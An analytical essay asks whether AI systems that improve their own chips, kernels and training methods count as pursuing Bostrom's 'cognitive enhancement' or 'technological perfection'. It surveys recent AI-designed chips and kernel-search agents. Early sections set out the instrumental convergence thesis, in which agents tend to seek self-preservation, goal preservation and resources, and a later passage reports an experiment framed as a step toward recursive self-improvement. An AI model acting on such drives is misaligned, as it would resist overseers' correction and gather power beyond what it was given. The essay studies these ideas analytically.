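# When an AI improves its own chips and algorithms: technology or cognitive enhancement?

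## Two instrumental goals and a case that fits both

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five goals that he expected almost any sufficiently intelligent agent to pursue, whatever else it wanted. Two of them are cognitive enhancement, which roughly means thinking better, and technological perfection, which roughly means having better tools.

Bostrom was writing about hypothetical machines. AI systems have since begun to help design chips, rewrite the low-level code that AI models run on, and search for better ways to train new models. This work seems to fall under both goals, since a faster chip is a better tool and also lets the AI running on it think faster. Whether the two goals really differ in such cases depends first on what Bostrom and others meant by them.

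An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with drivers. They have many possible destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so someone could predict the fuel stop without knowing where a driver was going.

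The instrumental convergence thesis applies the same reasoning to artificial agents. It holds that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom imagines one AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on an island and another that only wants to calculate digits of pi. Both would get further with better plans and more computers. His list of such goals also includes self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals) and resource acquisition, alongside cognitive enhancement and technological perfection.

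He cautions that the thesis lets an observer predict that an agent will pursue these goals, but not how, since a very intelligent agent may well find methods that nobody else has thought of. The observer can therefore predict only which categories of goal the agent will pursue, and the prediction is only as definite as those categories. If an observer expects an AI to seek cognitive enhancement but cannot say whether designing a chip would count, the prediction is not very informative.

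### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots, have the same basic parts. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how the model responds. When a user types a question, software turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer. It uses the result to choose the next fragment of the answer, then repeats the process for each fragment after that. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

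The multiplications happen on a chip, usually one designed to do many of them at once. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one heavy operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. A badly written kernel leaves much of the chip idle, waiting for data.

Training is the computation that sets the model's weights. It usually starts from random numbers, compares the model's output with examples or with a score, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the result. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. The training method specifies how to do this, including the choice of data, the layout of the layers and the rule for adjusting the weights.

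Improvements to these parts have different effects. If engineers move a model to a chip that is twice as fast, or rewrite its kernels to finish in half the time, the weights stay the same and the model gives the same answers sooner, apart from small rounding differences. This is an output-preserving change. Changing the weights changes the answers, for better or worse. A better training method leaves existing models as they are and produces a new one, which may be more capable for the same amount of computation or equally capable for less.

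### Bostrom's definitions

Cognitive enhancement, as Bostrom describes it, works through decisions. Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to make an agent decide better, and an agent that decides better is more likely to achieve its final goals. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and the matching of means to ends. He extends the argument to information, for which formal decision theory has an exact measure: the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. If U is what the agent cares about, a is an action and I is whatever the information turns out to reveal, then

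value of information = E[ max over a of E(U | a, I) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

On this measure, a fact that will never change a decision is worth nothing. Bostrom warns that the formula is idealised (an agent might, for example, value knowledge for its own sake), but it shows that the benefit of knowledge is supposed to come from its effect on decisions.

In his definition of technological perfection, better technology at its simplest means "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". The definition doesn't mention decisions, so a furnace that melts the same steel with less gas would qualify even if its owner made no wiser choices than before.

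Bostrom's first example of better technology is a software agent that wants "more efficient algorithms that enable its mental functions to run faster on given hardware". He turns to physical construction in the next sentence. Then, under resource acquisition, he points out that a superintelligence could use additional computers to run itself at greater speed and for longer. He lists faster thought as a benefit of both technology and resources, but not under cognitive enhancement.

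Some simple arithmetic shows how close these cases are. Let W be the number of operations that a piece of thinking requires, R the number of operations that one chip performs per second, and n the number of chips. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the time it takes is

t = W / (R × n)

A more efficient algorithm lowers W, a better chip raises R, and buying more chips raises n. Halving W, doubling R, or doubling n cuts an hour of thinking to half an hour. By Bostrom's definitions, the algorithm and the better chip are technology, while the additional chips are resources.

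The principle behind this last division is that technology gets more out of given inputs, while acquisition gets more inputs. The division also matters for cost, because halving the number of operations saves roughly half the electricity and doubling the number of chips does not. It is harder to see why cognitive enhancement should exclude speed. Suppose an agent has an hour to choose a plan and can examine 1,000 candidates. If its algorithms become twice as fast, it can examine 2,000, and if it judges plans reliably, the best of those will be at least as good as the best of the original 1,000. Faster algorithms can therefore improve the agent's decisions, which is the purpose of cognitive enhancement.

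If there is no deadline and the agent would have examined the same 1,000 plans anyway, the decision is the same and the agent has only saved time and power. "Technology" seems the natural word here. So the same algorithm can belong under either entry, depending on what the agent does with the time it saves.

The overlap doesn't make Bostrom's paper inconsistent. He introduces the entries as categories in which one may find convergent goals, without claiming that each goal fits only one category. He also remarks that resource acquisition is useful for much the same reasons as technological perfection. A list with overlapping entries can still be a good enough guide to what agents will want. The overlap is a problem only when someone treats the entries as separate predictions or wants to know which of the two a piece of evidence supports.

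### What the 2014 book changes

Bostrom reused the list in his 2014 book on superintelligence and kept the relevant passages almost word for word. Faster mental functions are still an example of technology, and the extra computers still come under resources.

Other chapters of the book are harder to reconcile with this. In the third, Bostrom describes speed superintelligence as one of several forms of superintelligence, and defines it as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs at 10,000 times the speed of the original and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, more generally treats doing the same intelligent things faster as one way of becoming more intelligent. An algorithm that sped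 up an agent's mental functions enough would therefore make the agent a superintelligence according to the third chapter, even though the seventh would count the algorithm as improved technology.

In the sixth chapter, Bostrom also classifies skills, naming six that would give an AI a strategic advantage. He places AI programming under "intelligence amplification", together with research on cognitive enhancement. "Technology research" covers the design of such things as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and he lists its uses as military force, surveillance and the colonisation of space. Under this classification, an AI that writes better code for itself is clearly on the cognitive side. The skills are divided by whether the improvement acts on the system's own intelligence or on the world outside it, whereas the list of goals uses a different test, whether the agent gets more output from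 a given input.

Bostrom also considers whether an AI could have one of the two skills without the other. He finds it conceivable that a specialised engineering AI might excel at technology research and be poor at everything else. But he has doubts, because such an AI might need a wide range of intellectual abilities just to interpret users' requests and deal with unexpected faults. If an AI could have one skill without the other, that would be some evidence that the two categories describe different things. That evidence would concern abilities, though, and an agent might still want both for the same reason.

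### Other ways of dividing the list

Bostrom credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom prefers to avoid the word because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would call that a drive.

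Omohundro (2008) begins with a drive towards self-improvement, which covers changes a system makes to both its software and its physical structure. His argument is that an ordinary action helps once, but a beneficial change to the system itself keeps helping with everything it does afterwards. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) mentions more efficient algorithms and a faster rate of learning as examples, and he treats changes to software and hardware as a single class of action.

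This division puts a new chip and a new algorithm in the same category as long as the AI uses both to think. A chip for a drone falls outside that category. The division avoids the overlap between Bostrom's two goals, but it requires an account of what counts as part of the system.

Omohundro's earlier paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), uses a different division, with four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Neither cognition nor technology is listed separately. The efficiency drive covers optimised algorithms, data compression, physical structures with every atom in its place, and the choice of which memories a system keeps. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a modest example from present-day computers. A system could store compressed data in main memory and unpack it only in the cache,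 the small, fast memory close to the processor. Human programmers would seldom go to the trouble, but the gain in speed might be worth it.

New algorithms and new devices, however, come under creativity. The distinction is therefore between getting more out of what a system already has and finding something new. An AI that tunes an existing kernel would be doing the first, and one that invents a different way to multiply matrices would be doing the second, although both compute the same product in less time.

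Omohundro can stretch a single drive over so much ground because he derives it from a general rule about dividing up resources. Suppose that a system has a fixed amount of memory, S, to share between two programs. They receive s₁ and s₂, which add up to S, and their running times T₁(s₁) and T₂(s₂) fall as they get more memory. The system wants the smallest total, T₁(s₁) + T₂(S − s₁). Setting the derivative with respect to s₁ to zero gives

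T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂)

Memory is best divided between the two programs when a little more would speed up either one by the same amount. If one program would benefit more, the system could gain by moving memory to it. Omohundro calls the general version the Resource Balance Principle. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he applies it to the number and power of a machine's processors, its memory, its network and its heat removal. When an audience member asked whether he had chip design in mind, he replied that designing chips, designing graphics processors and even designing arrangements of atoms were all instances of one abstract task.

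This is quite a persuasive argument that an AI would treat hardware and software alike, but it is less useful as a classification, because the principle applies to anything that anyone has to allocate. Omohundro extends it to the relative sizes of the heart and lungs, and to the structure of corporations.

In the Summit talk, Omohundro describes rational self-improving systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility, meaning what they value weighted by how likely they are to get it. This is very close to Bostrom's definition of technology as a way of turning inputs into valued outputs. If both descriptions are right, the whole agent, including its mind, is a piece of technology, and Bostrom's goal of cognitive enhancement is the part of his goal of technological perfection that concerns the mind.

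The old wiki of LessWrong, an online community with a long interest in AI risk, comes close to the reverse. Its page *Basic AI drives* presents itself as a summary of Bostrom's list, but it explains technological perfection first by its effect on the mind, saying that more powerful hardware and more efficient algorithms will increase an AI's cognitive capacities. Better engineering of physical structures comes second. Since the wiki's explanation of cognitive enhancement also begins with improvements in cognitive capacity, the first half of technological perfection becomes a means to cognitive enhancement. Bostrom wrote only that the mental functions would run faster. Inferring greater capacity from greater speed is a small step, and the planning example above suggests that it is often correct, but the wiki added it to what Bostrom wrote.

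The philosopher John Danaher puts the two goals under one heading in a 2014 commentary on Bostrom's book, on the website of the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies. The heading alone proves little, because he also pairs self-preservation with goal-content integrity, and he discusses the goals in each pair separately. But he also says that technologies of enhancement are an obvious way for an agent to improve its thinking, and that an AI, being technological itself, would try to integrate new technology with itself. A better tool usually remains separate from the person using it, while an AI may be able to make the tool part of what does the thinking. In that case, Danaher's commentary leaves no obvious point at which one goal ends and the other begins.

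Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, divides the two more cleanly. Its entry *Convergent instrumental strategies* has one list for cognition and another for material resources. The cognition list includes improving software, creating fast computing hardware and building large quantities of hardware that works in parallel. The material list includes factories and perfecting the technology in them. The lists group items by purpose, so Bostrom's faster algorithm and his additional computers both belong under cognition. The separation is still incomplete, because the material list also includes computing substrate and computation among the resources an AI would want to control.

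### Hardware and software are a different line

These disagreements are easy to confuse with the more familiar distinction between hardware and software, because hardware sounds like technology and an AI's software sounds like thought. The table crosses that distinction with the one between technological perfection and cognitive enhancement to show why a better chip isn't always the former, nor a better program always the latter.

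| | Serves the AI's own thinking | Serves some other task |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | The chip an AI thinks with | A chip in a drone |
| **Software** | The AI's inference code | Logistics software |

None of the four cells is empty. Bostrom's technology entry includes at least one item from each column, since it covers both algorithms for an agent's own mental functions and the engineering of physical structures. Arbital's cognition list corresponds to the left-hand column, including both hardware and software. The self-improvement drive in Omohundro's 2008 paper also corresponds to that column, if the chip and the code count as parts of the system. None of the three sources separates hardware from software, as the table's rows do.

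The same object can fit either category, depending on how it is used. A manufacturer can sell the same chip to a data centre that runs an AI model and to a company that builds drones. An engineer or an AI that makes this chip 20% faster improves both the model and the drones, and whether the result counts as an improvement in the AI's thinking depends on where the buyer installs the chip. Logistics software can also fit both categories, since an AI that consults a route planner before each decision has, in some sense, improved its planning.

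Many pairs of categories share members but remain useful because people care about what usually goes with each. The distinction between cognitive enhancement and technological perfection would matter if an agent had different reasons to pursue them. Bostrom's definitions suggest one such difference, since better thinking helps an agent by changing its decisions, while a better tool can help even if every decision stays the same.

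The distinction could also be based on circumstances. Bostrom attaches conditions to each goal. If one goal's conditions could hold without the other's for improvements to an AI's own chips and algorithms, an agent would in some situations have reason to pursue one goal and neglect the other.

Or the difference might lie in how quickly one improvement leads to another. A kernel that runs twice as fast lets the same model work faster on the next improvement, while better weights produce a model that may find improvements its predecessor could not. Bostrom argues in his book that a superintelligence of any form could in time develop the technology to create the others, so the gap may eventually close. But that could take a long time, and the difference would be real in the meantime. If chips, kernels and training methods differ in none of these respects, then choosing between Bostrom's two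 goals is only a matter of classification.

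## Designing better chips

A better chip looks more like an ordinary tool than any other improvement an AI might make for itself. Running a model on it doesn't change the model's weights, and another company's model could use the same chip. AI systems now do a good deal of the design work on such chips, though much more at some steps than at others.

### From specification to silicon

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets out what the chip is for, which units it contains, how much memory it has and how data moves around. Engineers then describe the circuits in a language such as SystemVerilog. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what happens to the chip's stored values at each tick of its clock. Synthesis software translates the RTL into a network of standard cells, which are ready-made circuits such as logic gates. Layout software then places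 the cells and routes the wires between them. After final checks, the team sends the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The first working chips arrive months later.

Conventional software took over logic synthesis and much of layout long ago. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov says that logic synthesis once seemed too abstract to automate and that placement programs now routinely outperform human designers.

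Machine learning at first only improved such programs. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to arrange existing blocks of circuitry, but it does not design the blocks themselves. It has contributed to three generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Google DeepMind described its layouts as "superhuman". Google's researchers published the method in 2021, and a long dispute followed. Critics, including Markov, argued that conventional tools did at least as well in a fair comparison, and Google's researchers replied that the critics had not run the method as published.

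Large language models brought AI into writing RTL. They can draft or rewrite a circuit description, run the design tools, read the reports and try again. *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, describes a likely division of labour in which conventional tools still do the heavy technical work and an AI directs them.

People still choose most architectures, although AI has begun to contribute. Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar at the University of California, Berkeley, used an AI system, ArchAgent, to design a rule for what a processor should discard when its cache is full. In two days it found a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on Google's multi-core workloads. Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that people still gave a lot of guidance and did more of the high-level thinking.

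The startup Architect Labs went further in November 2026 with a processor design called Frostbite. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, people picked the programs the processor had to run well. AI agents then read the literature, chose an unusual model of computation and designed a processor and a new instruction set around it. Frostbite has not yet been manufactured, but in simulation it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core that the company would not name, and 3.83 times on the 15 programs the agents had not used for tuning.

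The last checks before tape-out are still done with conventional tools. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that his team used them because there was no real alternative. Still, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends and directing a fleet of AI agents, took a small verified system from an empty repository to tape-out in five weeks.

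### Checking that a rewritten circuit behaves as before

An AI that rewrites a circuit can easily introduce an error that shows up only with unusual inputs. The simplest check is to simulate the old and new circuits on the same inputs and compare the outputs. But a multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than 580 years.

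Formal equivalence checking turns the comparison into a logic problem. The tool either proves that the two circuits agree on every input or produces an input on which they differ. A combinational check treats the values in the registers (the circuit's small internal stores) as inputs that can take any value, and compares what the two versions compute from them in a single clock cycle. A sequential check follows both versions over many clock cycles. Engineers need a sequential check when a rewrite changes the registers, as it may when it shortens a multiplication from two cycles to one.

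*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses both kinds. Each AI agent rewrites one small piece of a circuit, and a separate formal checker tries to prove that the result is equivalent to the original. If the rewrite fails, the agent receives the checker's counterexample and can try up to twice more. If it still fails, the original gates stay in place, so the circuit is less compact than it might have been but still correct.

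*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) describes a loop in which each rewrite must first pass a sequential equivalence check. The system then accepts it only if it draws less power than the last accepted version, adds no more than 10% to the original area and still meets the target clock speed.

Researchers have also trained models to predict whether two circuits are equivalent. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats such predictions mainly as a filter, because a statistical classifier cannot guarantee that it has ruled out every error. Random tests cannot guarantee this either. *ARES* (2026), another system for rewriting circuits with AI, runs 10,000 random inputs through each candidate and still requires a formal proof of the RTL.

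### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the semiconductor company Broadcom. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the architecture as its own and credited Broadcom with the silicon implementation and networking. It also said that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process".

OpenAI described what the models had changed in a November 2026 post. Engineers began using an early model, o3-mini, in early 2025. In the matrix unit, which does most of the multiplying and adding, one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles. In the vector unit, which handles other parallel operations, the models found circuits that could share hardware and ways to store fewer intermediate results. The team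 estimated that the models' proposals together saved about 13% of the vector unit's standard-cell area and 10% of the matrix unit's. The redesigned circuits worked in the finished chip.

Three months earlier, at the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI had reported an 8% saving in the vector unit. Both figures come from the company, and they may measure different things, since the later one counts only standard cells.

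OpenAI also credits its models with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Ho says this usually takes 18 months to two years. But ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first RTL, after much of the architectural work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, give about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members to tape-out in November 2025, which is still very fast for a first chip. AI probably deserves some of the credit, but Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending and a strong team, and Ho told Tom's Hardware that the architects had avoided difficult features such as stacking chips in three dimensions.

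In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compared the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three openly available models, two of them from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput and completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. At its fastest setting, it gave a single user of DeepSeek R1 about 700 tokens (fragments of text) per second, compared with 169 on the Nvidia system.

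SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark that OpenAI used, and Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider the comparison with these Nvidia systems somewhat unfair because Nvidia's newer Rubin, which has the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, is a closer match. Against the best published Rubin results, they found Jalapeño ahead on tokens per unit of power and about level on tokens per dollar. The benchmark uses single requests of moderate length, which are an easier load than the long exchanges that AI agents produce. OpenAI plans a small initial deployment by the end of 2026, and most of the chips should follow in the second half of 2027 or later.

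### Why a smaller multiplier is not a faster chip

A 15% saving on a multiplier probably means a smaller gain for Jalapeño as a whole, because the Hot Chips figures show such gains shrinking in larger units. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists improvements over human designs of 56% for one multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and sums 4-bit numbers, and 10% for an accumulator, which keeps a running total. The whole matrix unit, which also contains many other circuits, became only 10% smaller.

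The chip contains much more than the matrix unit. If a unit takes up a fraction f of the chip's area and shrinks by a fraction s, the chip shrinks by f × s. As a hypothetical example, if the matrix unit covered 30% of the chip, making it 10% smaller would free 3% of the chip's area.

Smaller circuits are also not automatically faster ones. Designers can use the free space for more arithmetic units, and OpenAI reports that the savings did let the team fit more computing power into the chip. Whether the extra units then shorten the wait for an answer depends on what was causing the wait. A chip has to carry out W operations at a rate R, and it also has to move an amount of data D from memory at a rate B. If it can do both at once, the time it takes is roughly

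t = max( W / R, D / B )

Better arithmetic circuits raise R, but they don't save time while D / B is the larger term. OpenAI notes that memory is the tighter constraint when a model generates its answer token by token. According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes per second from memory, so if each token requires 15.4 gigabytes of data, the reading takes a millisecond. Cutting the arithmetic from 0.4 to 0.2 milliseconds might then save energy, but it would save no time. Computation matters more during the earlier phase, when the model processes the prompt, and more arithmetic units can help there.

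Saving a clock cycle in the multiplier delivers each result sooner, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of results per second, because many two-cycle multipliers can already start a new multiplication every cycle.

Jalapeño's large advantage in the benchmark must therefore have causes besides the area savings, including newer memory, an architecture that keeps data close to the circuits that need it, and kernels, many of which AI also wrote. A revised version of the chip was in production by August and improves performance per watt by roughly another 25%. Tom's Hardware suggests that a jump this large points to design oversights in the first version, but says it is unclear whether AI or people were responsible.

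### AMD's chips and two small processor cores

AMD's chip designs are a harder test of circuit rewriting, because its engineers have refined them over many generations. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship GPU designs, over versions that were already heavily optimised. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models.) OpenAI equates this to about a year of normal progress, achieved in less than five months. The model rewrote the RTL, then used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacture. It also verified single-digit percentage gains on key blocks of its next flagship CPU, the general-purpose processor in a computer.

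Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly called the results "fantastic". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed which models it used or whether it had adapted them for the task. The 14% is also an upper figure for a combined measure of speed, size and power use. A circuit could reach it without being any faster, and only a gain in speed would directly let an AI think faster.

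To compare successive models, OpenAI set them a task that outsiders can inspect more easily. It gave each model the RTL of two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asked it to raise the number of instructions that the core executes per second:

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The product matters because raising one factor often lowers the other. A change that lets the core complete 20% more instructions per cycle but slows the clock by 25% makes the core 10% slower overall. OpenAI measured instructions per cycle on programs the models had not seen, and estimated clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check in simulation or grew to more than 16 times the original area. The best design OpenAI observed for each core scored 1.0.

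With about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both. In a second task, the models designed a core from written requirements. All five models scored higher on this task than when they tried to improve the existing RTL. OpenAI cautions that a model starting from scratch could leave out features of the original cores, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that do little for speed on the test programs.

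The scores measure progress between models better than readiness for real chip design. The area limit was very loose, OpenAI did not check timing after layout, and simulation can miss errors that a formal proof would catch. Some of the gains measured with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, might disappear with a commercial one. *ARES* used a commercial tool in its experiments because a weaker open-source tool would give the AI credit for improvements that a commercial tool makes on its own.

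### Redwood

Architect Labs announced an AI chip called Redwood in August 2026, three months before Frostbite. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper on the chip, two human architects wrote a high-level specification and an AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and kernels. The chip is meant for robots, drones and other devices that have to run a model on very little power.

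Redwood had no earlier version to serve as a reference for an equivalence check. The paper instead reports that the tests for every block exercised at least 95% of the code and of a prepared list of situations. Architect Labs adds in its press release that the first version it moved from simulation to hardware had no bugs. This evidence is weaker than an equivalence proof, particularly because the same AI system wrote both the design and its tests, so if it misread the specification, the same mistake could appear in both.

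The hardware is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs are useful for trying out designs but slower than purpose-built chips. The widely repeated claim that Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, refers to a version that nobody has built. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the underlying figures for a small model, Qwen3 0.6B.

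| | Tokens per second | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on an FPGA | 12.1 | – | Measured |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 28 | 2.59 W | Measured |
| Redwood on Samsung's 8 nm process | 49 | 1.335 W | Projected |

The measured Redwood is less than half as fast as the Jetson. The projected one is 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson and does about 3.4 times as much work per watt. Much of the difference between the two Redwood figures seems to come from clock speed. The Jetson ran at about 4.1 times the clock speed of the FPGA (1,020 MHz against 250 MHz), and the projected Redwood is about 4.0 times as fast as the measured one. The projection may be right, since factory-made chips run at much higher clock speeds than FPGAs. But the design has yet to go through layout and manufacture, where designs often lose some of their expected speed. Nvidia has meanwhile announced a faster Jetson for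 the first half of 2027 (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*).

Architect Labs also ran an experiment that it describes as an early step towards recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of an AI improves itself further. It installed Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Redwood, connected the model to Architect Labs' design system and had it search for ways to optimise its own operations. According to iXBT, the search found several improvements to the chip's timing and to the kernels. iXBT also describes the experiment as much narrower than what people usually mean by autonomous self-improvement. Qwen3 was one component of a larger system, and the experiment changed the hardware and software around it but not its weights.

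### Which of the two goals does a better chip serve?

All this work easily fits Bostrom's definition of technological perfection. A smaller multiplier computes the same product with less silicon, and a more efficient chip generates more tokens from the same electricity. The Synopsys tools confirmed that AMD's rewritten blocks produced the same outputs as before, and none of this work changed any model's weights.

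The equivalence checks compare a new block with the old block it replaces. They do not show that a model will give exactly the same answers on Jalapeño as on an Nvidia chip, because the two chips may round numbers differently. Shan and colleagues provide better evidence, having confirmed that models scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when run on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. The move to Jalapeño made the models faster but, by that measure, no more accurate.

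The benefits are also not tied to any one AI. Jalapeño runs DeepSeek's model as well as OpenAI's. AMD will sell its improved GPUs to many customers, including OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI has a large stake in their success, since it agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs and received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares (OpenAI, 2025).

The argument for cognitive enhancement is that inference chips are made to run AI models. Jalapeño's value lies almost entirely in letting those models do more thinking or do it sooner, although OpenAI's engineers also got the video game Doom to run on it as a demonstration. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres rather than money, so 1.5 times as much work per watt could mean 50% more thinking from the same power supply.

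Google's researchers have described their case in similar terms. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, proposed a circuit that Google then built into its next generation of TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls this an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Dean compares the chip to a body, but its main function is to run the AI that he compares to a brain.

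Bostrom's argument for cognitive enhancement, though, requires better decisions, and a faster chip produces those only if the AI uses the time saved to do more work. OpenAI expects Jalapeño to bring, among other benefits, faster ChatGPT answers and programming tasks that "can take more steps with less waiting". Getting the same answer sooner doesn't improve it, but additional steps might lead to a better program. An experiment could test this by giving one model an hour on each of two chips and comparing the quality of its work. The published Jalapeño benchmark holds the work fixed and measures time and power, so it is direct evidence for the technology label but only indirect evidence for the enhancement label.

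The AMD results are another case in which whether an improvement counts as technology or cognitive enhancement depends on where the chip ends up. OpenAI's models improved a GPU and a CPU by the same method, and nobody could tell from how the RTL was rewritten which of them would run AI models. Redwood would only run a drone's AI model, so it would serve an AI's thinking even though a chip in a drone seems like a clear example of hardware for some other task. It would both give the drone's manufacturer a better tool and let the model on board think faster.

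## Faster code for the same model

A new chip takes months to manufacture, but programmers can often make a model run much faster on the chips they already have by rewriting its kernels. This does not change the model's weights or, if the new kernels are correct, its answers.

### How a kernel can be faster and give the same result

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is a sum of n terms, each a number from a row of A times a number from a column of B. The product has n² entries, so it takes n³ multiplications. A simple kernel computes one entry at a time and reads a full row and a full column from memory for each, for a total of 2n³ reads.

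Most of these reads fetch numbers that the chip has fetched before, since every row of A contributes to n different entries. A better kernel loads a square tile of k × k numbers from each matrix into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. It then uses each number k times before moving on to the next pair of tiles. The number of reads falls to

2n³ / k

With n = 4,096 and k = 128, that is about 1 billion reads instead of 137 billion, for the same 69 billion multiplications. Larger tiles need fewer reads, but they have to fit in fast memory, and some sizes leave arithmetic units idle at the edges of the matrix. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so engineers usually have to find it by trial and error.

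Attention, the operation in which a model compares the tokens of a text with one another, has an even bigger problem with memory. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold these lists, the output is

O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A text of N tokens has N² scores, or 10 billion for 100,000 tokens, and a simple kernel writes them all to memory and reads them back.

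FlashAttention, a widely used attention algorithm, never stores the full table of scores. As *AVO* (2026), a paper on AI-driven searches for faster code, explains, it works through the keys in blocks and keeps running totals. For a single query with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the output is a weighted average of the values v₁, v₂ and so on:

O = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The kernel can build both sums one block at a time. To stop the exponentials from becoming too large, it subtracts the highest score so far, m, from every score. If a later block contains a higher score, m′, the kernel multiplies both sums by exp(m − m′). The final answer is mathematically the same. The first FlashAttention kernel came out in 2022, five years after the Transformer, the network design that most language models use (Ouyang and Guo, 2025, *KernelBench*).

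Rounding can still cause small differences because chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. A different tiling changes this order. The effect is usually negligible, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. There is no reason to expect the new answer to be better or worse on average.

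### How AlphaEvolve searches for faster code

AlphaEvolve, the Google agent that simplified a TPU circuit, also works on kernels. It needs a program to start from and an evaluator, which is code that checks and scores each candidate automatically. According to Google DeepMind, the search then runs in a loop:

1. A component called the prompt sampler puts together a prompt from programs that AlphaEvolve has already tried.
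2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. The quicker Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program, verifies its output and scores it. For a kernel, the score is mainly how long it takes to run.
4. A database stores the program and its score, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which programs to use in later prompts.

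The search can make progress without changing the Gemini models' weights because the database fills up with better programs for the models to build on.

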